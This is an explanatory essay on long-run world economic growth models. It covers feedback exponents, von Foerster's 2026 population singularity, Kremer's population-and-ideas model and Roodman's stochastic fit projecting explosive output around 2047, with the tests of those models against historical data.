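# Smooth acceleration, sudden transitions or slowdown: what feedback loops do to economic growth

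## How feedback shapes growth

Most research on economic growth covers single countries over a few decades. A much smaller literature covers the whole world over ten thousand years or more. Growth has sped up over that longer period, and a percentage gain that once took generations now takes a year. Better technology and a larger economy help produce further growth, while limited resources and the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas slow it. Researchers disagree about how these forces have balanced so far, and even more about their future effects.

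World output, also called gross world product, is the value of all the goods and services the world produces in a year. David Roodman compiled a series of it for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in 2020. The series starts in 10,000 BCE at $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars. That is an estimate based on 4 million people living on $400 each, a conventional figure for bare subsistence. The series ends in 2019 at about $74 trillion, twice the level of 2000.

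The growth rate is the percentage by which a quantity grows in a year, and the doubling time is how long the quantity takes to double at its current pace. The doubling time is roughly 70 divided by the percentage, so a quantity growing at 1% a year doubles in about 70 years and one growing at 7% doubles in about ten. Roodman's series doubles about fifteen and a half times from start to end. The latest doubling took 19 years, whereas evenly spaced doublings would have taken about 775 years each.

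These figures refer to total output, which can grow because there are more people or because each person produces more. Growth can look quite different depending on which measure is used. Trammell and Korinek (2023) point out in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* that output per person in industrial countries has grown at a nearly constant rate for two centuries, but the global growth rate has clearly risen over longer spans.

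### Positive and negative feedback

For long-run growth, feedback is best defined as positive when a higher level of a quantity raises its growth rate, and negative when a higher level lowers it. This is stricter than the usage of many people, who would say a savings account with a fixed 3% interest rate has positive feedback because money is making money. The account earns more dollars as the balance rises, but its growth rate stays at 3%, so it has neither kind of feedback. A bank that paid 3% on small balances and 5% on large ones would create positive feedback. Yeast in a sealed jar of sugar water has negative feedback, because as the yeast multiplies, less sugar remains for each cell and the colony grows more slowly.

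*Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities* (Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues, 2007) contrasts animals with cities. An animal's energy use rises only with the three-quarters power of its body mass, so a bigger body has less energy per gram, and growth slows until it stops. In American cities, the number of new patents rose with population to the power 1.27. A city twice the size of another produced about 2.4 times as many patents, or a fifth more per person. If such gains go into further growth, a city's size helps it grow larger still.

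Population size affects the growth rate only when people affect one another. Two villages that each grow by 1% a year make a district that also grows by 1% a year, an observation that Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, takes from a 1960 paper by the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues. When people do affect one another, a larger population can slow growth, because more people compete for the same fields, or speed it up, because each person has more neighbours whose inventions they can copy.

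### The growth equation

One equation covers all of these cases:

growth rate = s × level^B

The level might be world output, population or the state of technology. The units are arbitrary, so let the starting level be 1; then s is simply the growth rate at the start. The feedback exponent, B, fixes how strongly the growth rate depends on the level, because each doubling of the level multiplies the growth rate by 2^B. If t is the number of years since the start, the solution is

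level = (1 − s × B × t)^(−1/B)

When B is above zero, the bracket falls to zero at t = 1/(sB), and the level goes to infinity. This growth is hyperbolic, and that finite date is the singularity. When B is zero, the formula reduces to exponential growth. When B is below zero, the bracket keeps growing, and the level rises forever at a falling percentage rate.

Take s = 1% a year.

| B | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Singularity |
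|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 years | 25 years | 12.5 years | year 100 |
| 0.5 | 59 years | 41 years | 29 years | year 200 |
| 0 | 69 years | 69 years | 69 years | none |
| −0.5 | 83 years | 117 years | 166 years | none |

With B = 1, every doubling takes half the remaining time. The level is 2 at year 50, 10 at year 90 and 100 at year 99. Infinitely many doublings fit into a century because the doubling times (50 years, 25, 12.5 and so on) never add up to more than 100 years.

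The exponent B need not be 1 for a singularity. Any positive power of the level is enough, however small, as Johansen and Sornette (2001) note in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*. Roodman made the same point in a comment on Ben Garfinkel's essay *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). He argued that evidence against B = 1 is not evidence against B > 0, and that whether growth accelerates towards a singularity depends on whether B > 0. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones solve the same equation with technology as the level, and get an explosion only if the exponent exceeds zero.

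In this solution, the time remaining before the singularity always equals 1/(B × the current growth rate). AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* applies a fitted version of the equation to the historical record and reports that an economy growing at 1% a year would have about 200 years to go, which is what the formula gives for B = 0.5. It also reports that actual growth fell well behind this trend during the twentieth century.

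B is best read as the net effect of opposing forces. Johansen and Sornette show how its sign can change. In the standard model of a crowded population, growth slows as numbers approach a limit set by food and space, which is negative feedback. But people also raise the limit, with irrigation, fertiliser and vaccines. If the limit rises more than proportionally with population, crowding no longer holds growth back, and the growth rate rises with numbers. The balance between these forces need not stay the same for ten thousand years, and much of the dispute is about whether it has.

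In the equation, a negative B slows growth but never stops it, whereas animals do stop growing. Bettencourt and colleagues get a true plateau by adding upkeep, the resources needed to maintain what already exists. Growth ends when upkeep uses all the available resources.

### Acceleration without a singularity

In super-exponential growth, the growth rate keeps rising, so doubling times shrink. Under the equation above, all such growth ends in a singularity because the equation uses a power of the level. Under other equations, growth can keep accelerating without reaching a singularity.

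Another rule is "change = A log A", an example from Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), where A is the level and log is the natural logarithm. Dividing by A gives a growth rate of log A. This rate rises with the level, but very slowly, since a logarithm eventually grows more slowly than any positive power of A. If the rule is scaled by 1% a year and A starts at 2, the first four doublings take 69, 41, 29 and 22 years. The doubling times keep shrinking, but their sum grows without limit, as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on does, so there is no date by which infinitely many doublings have happened.

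Under this rule, the level squares every 69 years, going from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. It reaches 65,536 after 277 years, when growth is 11% a year. This is called double-exponential growth because the logarithm of the level itself grows exponentially.

Roodman describes a model that Ronald Lee published in 1988, in which the growth rates of population and technology depend on the logarithms of their levels. Its solutions are double exponentials, which can accelerate without limit but never reach a singularity. Michael Kremer's 1993 adaptation used powers of the levels instead, which made a singularity possible again. Both models described much the same history, and a logarithm and a small power can look very similar over a limited range of data, so a record of rising growth rates cannot by itself establish that a singularity lies ahead. Trammell and Korinek call unbounded acceleration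 a "Type I" growth explosion and infinite output in finite time a "Type II" explosion.

### What a singularity means

A singularity is a property of an equation. No quantity of wheat, steel or people can be infinite, so an equation with a singularity must stop being accurate before the date of the singularity. In the example with B = 1, the economy would be doubling every twelve hours by the last day of year 99, but the equation would have stopped being accurate long before then.

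Von Foerster and his colleagues fitted the growth equation to two thousand years of world population and, tongue in cheek, placed the singularity on Friday, 13 November 2026. That date has now passed. According to Open Philanthropy, population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020, so the equation began to fail more than half a century before the predicted date. It had nonetheless described many centuries of growth rather well. Its earlier fit and its later failure are both relevant when someone fits a similar curve to world output.

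Delay is one possible reason that output would not become infinite. Roodman works through an economy with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, which together produce one unit of output. Over a generation, reinvestment doubles everything. Twice the labour, capital and skills give twice the output, and twice the technology doubles it again, to 4. Reinvestment is now four times as large, so each input goes from 2 to 6 and output from 4 to 36. One more round raises output to 1,764. Growth accelerates sharply, but each round takes a generation, and no finite number of rounds makes output infinite. The smooth equation reaches infinity only because it treats every improvement as instantly available for making the next one.

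Resource depletion could also stop explosive growth. When Roodman added natural resources that production uses up, his simulated explosion turned into a collapse. Bettencourt and colleagues find something similar for cities, where growth driven by innovation runs short of resources before the singularity and collapses unless a major innovation resets the process. Each reset delays the collapse for less time than the one before, so the innovations have to come faster and faster.

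Johansen and Sornette write that singularities "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". That may be too strong as a general rule, since the equation that produces the singularity could be the wrong one. Even if the equation has fitted past data well, we cannot tell from its singularity whether steady growth, a plateau or a collapse comes next.

### Jumps, transitions and accelerations

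People use the phrase "paradigm shift" for at least three different events, and arguments about growth often slide from one to another.

A jump is a sudden rise in the performance of one technology above its earlier trend. If batteries have been improving by 5% a year, for example, a new chemistry might deliver twenty years' worth of progress at once, after which they go back to improving by 5% a year. Batteries would then be permanently better than they would have been without the jump, but the economy's growth rate may not have changed.

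A transition is a lasting rise in the economy's growth rate that happens quickly compared with the doubling time before it. If output used to double once in a thousand years, a change spread over two centuries still counts as quick. In an economy that grows by 2% a year, a one-off gain of 10% puts output permanently about five years ahead of its old path. A transition to 4% a year makes output nearly four times as large after seventy years as it would otherwise have been, and the gap keeps widening.

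Steady acceleration can look like a sudden break on a graph. In the example with B = 1, a graph running from year 0 to year 99 ends at a level of 100. The level at year 50 is only 2, and nine-tenths of the rise comes in the last nine years. The same rule operates throughout, though a reader would naturally ask what happened around year 90.

On ordinary axes, world output is almost flat for millennia, then nearly vertical. Roodman replotted it on a logarithmic scale, which turns exponential growth into a straight line, and the series still curved upwards. He then rescaled time, evenly spacing the points 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years before 2047, the median date at which output becomes infinite in his fitted model. On these axes the data lay close to a straight line, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions appeared only as small deviations from it. This suggests smooth acceleration,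 but axes that compress the data so much would also make a real break look small. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* argues that a one-off transition around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well.

### Four views of the long run

There are four competing views of past and future economic growth. The smooth-acceleration view is that for most of history growth sped up because the economy was getting larger, and that the Industrial Revolution was a steep part of one continuous curve. A second view is that the economy has passed through a few distinct growth modes, such as foraging, farming and industry, each with a roughly constant growth rate and a fairly quick transition to the next. A third is that positive feedback did drive past acceleration but has since weakened, as richer people have fewer children and new ideas take more effort to find. The fourth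 is that a technology able to improve itself, with AI as the leading candidate, could create a new feedback loop and suddenly break the trend, whatever pattern past growth followed.

Smooth acceleration and distinct modes are rival accounts of the same history, so at most one can be right about any given period. The other two views are compatible, since the old feedback through population could have faded and machines that do research could still supply a new one.

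## The view that growth accelerated smoothly: more people, more ideas, more people

In the smooth-acceleration view, a larger population comes up with more ideas, those ideas let the same land feed more people, and growth speeds up over time. If this feedback loop drove most past growth, it can explain the Industrial Revolution without a special cause.

### The population curve of 1960

Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published an early version of this view in *Science* in November 1960. Crowding slows population growth in most species, but they thought humans were an exception because humans communicate. Creatures that cannot coordinate are in effect competing with one another, whereas people can pool what they know to overcome natural limits, and larger groups do this better. They therefore used the growth equation with population as the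 level, and estimated the exponent from the historical record.

That record consisted of 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to the 1950s. The best fit had a feedback exponent B of almost exactly 1, so each doubling of the population doubled its growth rate:

population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The estimates typically differed from this curve by about 7%. The three calculated that, using the evidence of their day, Charlemagne could have predicted the date of the singularity to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

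The decimal .87 puts the date in mid-November 2026, with a margin of error of five and a half years either way. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The forecast assumed no nuclear war or similar disaster, a cooperative world society and unlimited food, according to Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D*. Von Foerster and his colleagues used the curve to argue for birth control, with families of just over two children.

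The next table sets the curve beside actual population.

| Year | Curve (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 |
| 1970 | 3.28 | 3.69 |
| 1980 | 3.97 | 4.45 |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.33 |
| 2026 (January for the curve) | 205 | 8.3 |

World population stayed above the curve for over thirty years. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists his 1987 note in *Science*, titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Population was still slightly ahead in 1994, halfway to the date, according to Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* It fell behind soon afterwards. By 2016 the curve required population to double every five years (Shendruk, 2026, *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*). The actual population is about 8.3 billion (DeGeurin, 2026, *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*).

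Population growth fell below the rate the curve predicted before population itself fell below the curve. In the 1970s the curve predicted growth of about 1.9% a year, and actual growth was roughly that. In the 1980s it predicted 2.4%, but actual growth was 1.8%. Population stayed above the curve for another decade only because it was already above it when growth fell short. Growth fell short because people chose to have fewer children, not because of famine. Von Foerster's equation didn't allow for that choice.

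### Kremer's model

Von Foerster and his colleagues had assumed that populations grow faster as they get larger. In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, Kremer (1993) derived the same result from economics. He combined Thomas Malthus's idea that technology limits population with Simon Kuznets and Julian Simon's idea that more people means more potential inventors.

The derivation starts with how the economy produces things. Output, Y, depends on technology A, population P and land T:

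Y = A × P^α × T^(1−α)

The exponent α is below 1, so extra workers on the same land add less and less. Kremer puts land's share, 1 − α, at about one-third on a generous estimate, which makes α two-thirds. Land is fixed, so let T be 1. Dividing by population then gives income per person:

income per person = A / P^(1/3)

If technology stands still and the population grows eightfold, income halves.

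The next step is the Malthusian assumption that population grows when income is above subsistence and shrinks when it is below. Income therefore keeps returning to subsistence, which requires P^(1/3) to rise in proportion to A, so population rises with the cube of technology. If a better plough makes technology 10% more productive, income rises by 10% at first. Population then grows until it is 33% larger (1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.33) and income is back where it began. For small changes, each 1% gain in technology supports about 3% more people.

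The last step concerns ideas. Each person has the same small chance of inventing something, and everyone can use the result. Twice as many people therefore improve technology twice as fast:

growth rate of technology = g × P

where g measures how inventive each person is. Since population grows three times as fast as technology,

growth rate of population = 3 × g × P

This is the growth equation with B = 1. If technology improved at a steady rate regardless of numbers, population would grow exponentially instead.

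The Malthusian step has fairly good support. *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011) compared countries between the years 1 and 1500 and found that better land and technology went with denser populations, but not with clearly higher incomes. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones, 1999) takes as a basic fact that living standards rose very little for thousands of years while technology and population grew.

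The assumption that income stays at subsistence level is only an approximation, because population takes time to grow. As technology improves faster, population growth lags further behind it and income slowly rises. In the fuller version of his model, Kremer adds that richer people eventually have fewer children, so population growth peaks and then falls. That version has no population singularity in or near 2026.

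The step about ideas is more open to question. It assumes that twice as many people have twice as many ideas, and also that each idea improves technology by the same percentage, however advanced technology already is. A more general rule, which Kremer takes from Charles Jones, relaxes both assumptions:

growth rate of technology = g × P^λ / A^β

Here λ measures the gain from having more researchers at once. It is below 1 if they duplicate one another's work and above 1 if they stimulate one another. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Because technology rises with the cube root of population in a Malthusian economy, the feedback exponent becomes

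B = λ − β/3

If every invention adds the same absolute amount to technology, β is 1. If λ is also 1, B is two-thirds, and growth still accelerates towards a singularity. So ideas can get harder to find without ending the acceleration, as long as each improvement brings enough new people to look for them. Kremer shows that λ = 1.2 and β = 0.6 would fit both past and present. These values give B = 1 in a Malthusian world, and steady technological growth of 2% a year in a modern country whose population grows by 1% a year regardless of its technology.

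### Why shared ideas give increasing returns

Any number of farmers can use the same method of crop rotation, while a field can feed only so many families. Economists call the method non-rival because one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else. Inventing it also takes the same effort whether ten people use it or ten million.

Suppose a village of a hundred people builds an exact copy of itself on equally good land. With twice the fields, oxen and workers, it gets twice the harvest, without having to invent the plough again. Doubling all the tangible inputs is therefore enough to double output, and any improvement in technology raises output further. Fixed land weakens this effect but doesn't remove it. With α at two-thirds, doubling the population alone raises output by 59%, and doubling technology as well multiplies the original output by 3.2.

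Roodman traces the argument about inventors to a 1960 paper in which Kuznets observed that a growing population contains more geniuses, whose discoveries can benefit everyone. This does not imply that populous countries should be richer or grow faster than small ones, because ideas cross borders. Kremer's example is Belgium, which had fewer people than Zaire but could use the inventions of at least as many people as Zaire could.

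China and India are a harder case, since both had huge populations but produced little research in the twentieth century. Poverty may make people less inventive, so a baby boom that lowers incomes could slow invention. On Kremer's figures, this happens only if a person's chance of inventing something rises faster than the cube of income. The problem is even smaller over the long run, because in his model the population grows after technology has improved, and income does not fall.

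### A million years of population figures

Kremer tested the model on 37 intervals between 1 million BCE and 1990, comparing the population growth rate in each interval with the population at its start. Each additional billion people was associated with growth about 0.52 percentage points a year faster (standard error 0.026). There would be no such relationship if technology had improved at a pace independent of population. The fitted line passed almost exactly through zero, as the model requires, and population size accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates.

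The result held under several changes of method. Giving long intervals more weight left the slope at 0.50, although the share of variation explained fell to 62%. Figures from three other demographers gave slopes between 0.50 and 0.82. When Kremer estimated the feedback exponent instead of assuming it was 1, he got values from 0.91 to 1.43, depending on the weighting and on whether the data stopped in 1960. He advised readers to take these estimates "with a grain of salt".

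A high share of explained variation is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly all the variation comes from the last few centuries. Growth in antiquity was so slow that a line through zero could misstate the rate by a factor of ten and still pass very close to the points. Kremer answers that the trend began before industrialization. Population grew by less than 0.00073% a year from 200,000 BCE to 10,000 BCE, by 0.037% from then until the year 1, and by 0.073% from the year 1 to 1600.

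These averages rise, but not in the proportion that B = 1 requires. In Kremer's table, the average population between the years 1 and 1600 was about thirteen times its average over the preceding ten thousand years. With B = 1, growth should also have been about thirteen times as fast, but it only doubled.

Another weakness is that a variable that grew exponentially over time could, at some settings, replace population in Kremer's regression, though he doubts that any obvious economic variable grew that way. He also found signs of a break around 1800 when he left out the data after 1960. He suggested that people may have become more productive at research then, or that a group of related inventions arrived together. Either explanation would add something to the basic loop.

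### Regions that the sea cut off

Comparing separate societies tests this view without relying on growth rates over time. Around 10,000 BCE, melting ice raised the sea and flooded the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the much smaller Flinders Island nearby. The regions then had almost no contact for more than eleven thousand years. If they began with similar technology and population density, the larger ones had more inventors and should have advanced faster.

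Kremer compared the regions as they were in about 1500. He also calculated the density his model gives for each region, after choosing the inventiveness parameter to match the Old World's actual density.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km², about 1500 | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (by construction) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
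| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | 0 | not calculated |

Technology followed the same order as land area. The Old World was ahead, the Americas had cities and elaborate calendars, and mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering. The Tasmanians lacked the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The people of Flinders Island died out about four thousand years after the sea isolated them. If size made no difference, the four inhabited regions would fall into this order by chance one time in 24, or one time in 120 with Flinders Island included.

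The ordering of the regions supports the model better than the numbers do. The model predicts a population density for the Americas that is less than a sixth of the estimate. Matching the Old World's density also requires inventiveness more than six times as high as the regression suggests. With inventiveness that high, the Old World would have been growing by about 1.4% a year in 1500, whereas Kremer's table shows world growth of 0.25% a year over the following century. Kremer attributes part of the mismatch to uncertain starting populations and to counting sub-Saharan Africa as part of the Old World.

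Even the ordering could be explained by land area rather than population. A larger landmass has more kinds of wild plants and animals, and so more that people can domesticate. The biggest region could have pulled ahead for that reason, even if the number of inventors made no difference. The comparison is strong evidence against the idea that technology advances at the same pace everywhere regardless of size, but it covers only five regions, so it cannot be used to separate the effect of people from the effect of land.

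### World output

Kremer's simple model holds income per person constant, so it cannot explain a world in which people also became richer. Korotayev, in *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Development*, extends the loop to world output. Using the economist Angus Maddison's estimates for the years 1 to 1973, he fits

output = constant / (2005.56 − year)²

Von Foerster's population curve had a power of about 1, so population roughly doubles each time the time left before the singularity halves. Output, with a power of 2, quadruples over the same interval, and in that sense it grew faster than a simple hyperbola. Its feedback exponent, B, is nevertheless lower, at 0.5, because output has to quadruple for its growth rate to double. AI Impacts reports a range equivalent to B between 0.5 and 0.75 from another historical series, and Roodman's preferred estimate is 0.55.

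Korotayev explains the square of population by dividing income into subsistence and surplus. Better technology feeds more people and also raises the surplus per person in proportion to population. The total surplus, which is the surplus per person times the number of people, therefore rises with population squared.

The curve accounts for 99.9% of the variation in output, but that figure depends mostly on the largest and most recent values. For the year 1, the same equation gives output of about $4.3 billion in 1990 dollars, or $25 for each of the 170 million people then alive, far below the $400 needed for bare subsistence. The squared relationship properly describes only the surplus, which was a small part of ancient output. The close fit is therefore evidence mainly about the industrial period. Output also departed from the curve after 1973, and it did not become infinite in July 2005,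 when the curve reaches its singularity.

### Invention or the spread of farming

A feedback loop between world population and ideas requires people to learn from one another, but for most of history people in Tasmania and Sicily could not. Korotayev replies that most people already lived within one network. Wheat, cattle, the wheel and iron-working spread across Eurasia and North Africa over centuries or millennia, and by the end of the first millennium BCE the overwhelming majority of humanity lived in the connected zone. Isolated groups were too small to affect the world total. Korotayev also treats the hyperbolic trend as evidence of this network, which is circular, but the spread of crops and metalworking is independent evidence.

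That reply leads to a more serious objection. If farming-era populations grew mainly because farmers carried known crops and animals into new territory, then invention was not the main cause of that growth. In Kremer's production equation, twice as much farmland supports twice as many people at the same income, even if technology doesn't change.

The figures for early farming fit this account poorly. Kremer's fitted slope implies growth of about 0.004% a year for the 7 million people alive in 4000 BCE, but his table gives 0.07%, almost twenty times as much. The fit is much closer for the 610 million people alive in 1700, when the slope implies 0.32% and the table gives 0.33%. Kremer suggests that the settlement of new land may have raised growth before 200 BCE.

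A defender of the loop can answer that somebody first had to domesticate wheat, and that adapting it to new soils and climates took many more small inventions. *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture* describes very limited technological progress over tens of thousands of years before farming, when there were only a few million people to have ideas. Copying can also create positive feedback, since people with more neighbours have more chances to learn. Von Foerster's argument about communication never required the shared knowledge to be new.

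Feedback from invention can continue as long as there are new things to find, but feedback from spreading a fixed set of crops ends once every suitable region has them. Much of the growth before 200 BCE may have come from spreading crops. The evidence for a lasting loop between people and ideas therefore comes mainly from the isolated regions and from the centuries between about 1400 and 1960, when growth rose roughly in line with population except during major wars and the fall of the Ming dynasty.

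## A model of world output that allows for chance

A curve like von Foerster's gives one population for each year, with no allowance for chance. Plagues, wars and lucky inventions push the real figures away from any such curve, and we can't tell from the curve alone how big a gap would count against it. David Roodman built a model that lets us judge this, and it is the most rigorous version so far of the smooth-acceleration view. Roodman wrote the paper describing the model in June 2020, using data up to 2019, and posted it on a preprint server in May 2026.

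### How a shock carries forward

Earlier researchers mostly drew a curve through the historical figures and reported no margin of error. A plague is then one low point with no effect on the rest of the curve. Kremer improved on this by predicting growth in each interval from the population at its start. But he attached one simple random error to each interval, whether it lasted ten years or thousands. Suppose his growth rule holds over five years, apart from chance. A shock in those years changes the population, which changes growth over the next five, so the error over ten years is no longer a simple random addition. The mismatch grows with the length of the interval, and it probably makes extreme outcomes look rarer than they are.

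Under the growth equation, the effect of a lucky invention that adds 10% to output depends on B. If B is zero, the economy stays 10% ahead of its old path for ever. If B is 0.55, an economy growing at 1% a year also speeds up, to about 1.05%, and the singularity comes nine years sooner. With the same B, a 10% gain in an ancient economy growing at 0.01% a year brings the singularity forward by more than 900 years.

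Roodman's model therefore adds two terms to the growth equation:

growth rate = s × level^B + δ + shock

The first term is the familiar feedback, which he interprets as the return on reinvested output. The second, δ, is negative if tools wear out and people forget skills. The shock is a small random push at every instant, and each push changes the level from which later growth proceeds. The mathematics comes from Kiyosi Itô, who developed a calculus for random processes in the mid-twentieth century, and economists have long used it to price financial options. Given a starting level, the model yields a probability distribution for output at any later date. A single fit can therefore cover the whole series, even though its figures are 5,000 years apart at the start and nine years apart at the end.

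Roodman compared the methods by simulating many histories with a known B, then estimating B from each with both methods. His estimates had a standard deviation of 0.05, against 0.136 for Kremer's method. The comparison somewhat favours his method, since his own model produced the histories.

### The figures and their margins

The main series has 36 figures for world output, 24 for 1700 or earlier. Each is an estimate of population multiplied by an estimate of income per person. For income, Roodman uses the subsistence figure for 10,000 BCE and Angus Maddison's estimates for the years 1 and 1000 and from 1500 onwards. He fills the gaps by assuming that income rose and fell with population. The estimate of world income per person therefore falls slightly between 1300 and 1400, from $551 to $541, although European incomes probably rose after the Black Death.

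In the first ten thousand years of the series, population rises 42-fold while income per person rises only 17%. Almost all the growth in output over this period therefore comes from population growth, so uncertainty in the population estimates carries over to the output estimates.

To allow for this, Roodman borrowed margins of error from a database built for climate research. They run from ±100% in 10,000 BCE to ±75% in the year 1, ±25% in 1700 and ±1% in 2000. With h as the margin, each figure gets a weight of

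1 / (1 + 2h²)

The earliest figure counts a third as much as a modern one, the figure for the year 1 about half as much as a modern one, and the figure for 1700 nearly as much as a modern one. Such weights can't correct an error that many estimates share. Published population figures rarely differ by more than 30%, but scholars have copied and adjusted one another's numbers for decades, so the agreement between the figures is weaker evidence than it seems.

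Annual figures exist after 1950, but the preferred fit uses only one per decade, plus 2019. Booms and recessions tend to cancel out over a few years, and Roodman suspected that including them would make the long-run feedback look weaker than it is.

### An explosion in 2047

The preferred fit gives B = 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by nearly half. A purely exponential model fits much worse, and a statistical test decisively rejects it.

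Because of the shocks, the model gives a range of possible dates for the singularity. Starting from actual output in 2019, output reaches infinity by 2047 in half of the possible futures. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) gives that median a 95% margin of 16 years either way. The next table compares four versions of the fit. The last column shows the chance, starting from the first date in each sample, that output would have dwindled and never exploded.

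| Sample | B (standard error) | Median explosion year | Chance of never exploding |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 10,000 BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 (0.05) | 2047 | 1 in 6 billion |
| From 10,000 BCE, annual figures after 1950 | 0.43 (0.04) | 2073 | 15% |
| From 1 million BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.63 (0.04) | 2041 | 61% |
| From 1 million BCE, annual figures after 1950 | 0.52 (0.03) | 2060 | 98% |

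B is well above zero in every row, and every median date falls between 2041 and 2073. The last column varies enormously because of the decay term. Below a certain level of output, decay outweighs reinvestment and the economy tends to shrink. In the bottom row that level is $77 million a year, but estimated output a million years ago was $50 million, so on that fit takeoff was very unlikely. Roodman allows that this could be true, since only a species that did take off would be around to calculate the odds. He also says that the model is surely incomplete, and that it may be unreasonable to expect one set of parameters to hold before and after the origin of language. That is one reason he prefers to start in 10,000 BCE.

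Starting from the 2019 level of output, the preferred fit gives a probability of about 10^-69 that output never eventually explodes. The probability is so small because output would have to fall to roughly a millionth of its present level before decay took over. This assumes the model is right, and the chance that it's wrong is vastly larger.

Changing the ancient data makes little difference. When Roodman lowered every figure in proportion to its margin of error, cutting the earliest to 37% of its original value, B fell to 0.49 and the median date moved to 2050. Raising them all in the same way gave 0.62 and 2043. These checks move all the early figures in the same direction, so they test for a general bias but tell us less about errors that would change the shape of the curve, such as misdating a few centuries of growth.

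Roodman also tried a rival series by the economist Brad De Long, which ends in 2000. For a fair comparison, he cut his own series off in the same year. De Long's figures gave B = 0.52 and a median explosion date of 2022, which has now passed, while Roodman's gave B = 0.60 and 2031. Adding the figures for 2010 and 2019 extended Roodman's series by 19 years and moved its median explosion date 16 years later, from 2031 to 2047.

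### Why steady growth is hard to explain

Roodman argues that economic theory has more trouble explaining two centuries of fairly steady growth in rich countries than an explosion within decades, even though that steady record makes an explosion sound absurd. The standard model, which Robert Solow and Trevor Swan developed in the 1950s, predicts a constant growth rate by assuming that technology and the workforce grow at constant rates, for reasons outside the model. Only capital depends on output, and adding capital alone brings diminishing returns, so the economy settles down to the pace set by technology and the workforce.

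That assumption looks odd over thousands of years, because richer societies can feed more people and pay for more research. Roodman therefore let output feed back into every input: technology, capital, population and skills. Steady growth then almost never occurs. The single-variable equation produces it only when B is exactly zero. With several inputs, it requires an equally exact balance among them, and nothing in the model pushes the economy towards that balance.

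With plausible numbers, the model tends toward explosive growth even when ideas get much harder to find. In Roodman's worked example, this tendency would disappear only if each doubling of technology cut the technological gain from a given amount of research spending to less than 1/512 of its previous level. Using American data from 1930 to 2015, he calculates that each doubling cut the gain to about an eighth, a far smaller decline. Over the whole twelve thousand years, a B of 0.55 implies that the gain from a given amount of spending hardly changed. All of these results depend on population responding to output, as the other factors in the model do.

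In such an economy, a tiny difference at the start can separate stagnation from explosion. Roodman ran a simulation that began with plenty of people and very little technology, capital or skill. Population was 1, and each of the other inputs was 0.03117. The economy stayed close to stagnation for many centuries, then shot up to infinity around the year 1800. He chose the starting value to produce that date, so the date is not evidence of anything. When he lowered the other inputs to 0.03107, about a third of one percent less, decay outweighed growth and the economy never took off. He knows of no way to tell which will happen without running the simulation.

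This is also why he puts chance into the main model. No one will ever know the ancient stocks of technology and skill precisely, and random shocks are a workable substitute for the missing detail. He can also defend using a single variable, because as a system of several inputs nears its singularity, all the growing inputs approach infinity at the same date, and each comes to follow an equation much like the simple one. The defence is weaker for the long Malthusian era, when population and income limited each other in a way one variable can't reproduce.

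### Testing the model against later history

Roodman simulated 10,000 alternative histories starting in 10,000 BCE, and actual output stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations. This is weaker support for the model than it seems, because he had chosen the parameters to fit the same data and the simulated histories differ enormously. In a sample of twenty, output exploded by 3000 BCE in one history and had still not exploded by 5000 CE in others.

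A stricter check compares each figure with the range the model predicts from the figure before it. If the model is right, the figures should be spread evenly across the percentiles of their predicted ranges, and one figure's percentile should not help predict the next. The preferred fit passes the first test, though having so few figures makes that test easy to pass. It fails the second, because high percentiles come in runs and so do low ones.

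The most demanding test is to predict each figure using only earlier data. Roodman fitted the model to the figures up to 1700 and simulated the next 120 years. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulated paths. He then added the 1820 figure to predict 1870, and the 1870 figure to predict 1913. Both times actual output was again above the 90th percentile, even though the model now included the earlier rise. The odds of output being that high by chance at any three given dates are one in a thousand. The figures for 1990, 2000, 2010 and 2019 were all on the low side of the model's predictions.

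The table below compares actual growth in each period with the growth the preferred equation gives without shocks, starting from actual output at the beginning of the period. The right-hand column is calculated from Roodman's published parameters.

| Period | Actual growth (% a year) | Fitted equation (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1600–1700 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 1700–1820 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1820–1870 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
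| 1870–1913 | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| 1960–1970 | 4.9 | 2.3 |
| 1980–1990 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| 2000–2010 | 3.8 | 5.7 |
| 2010–2019 | 3.5 | 7.1 |

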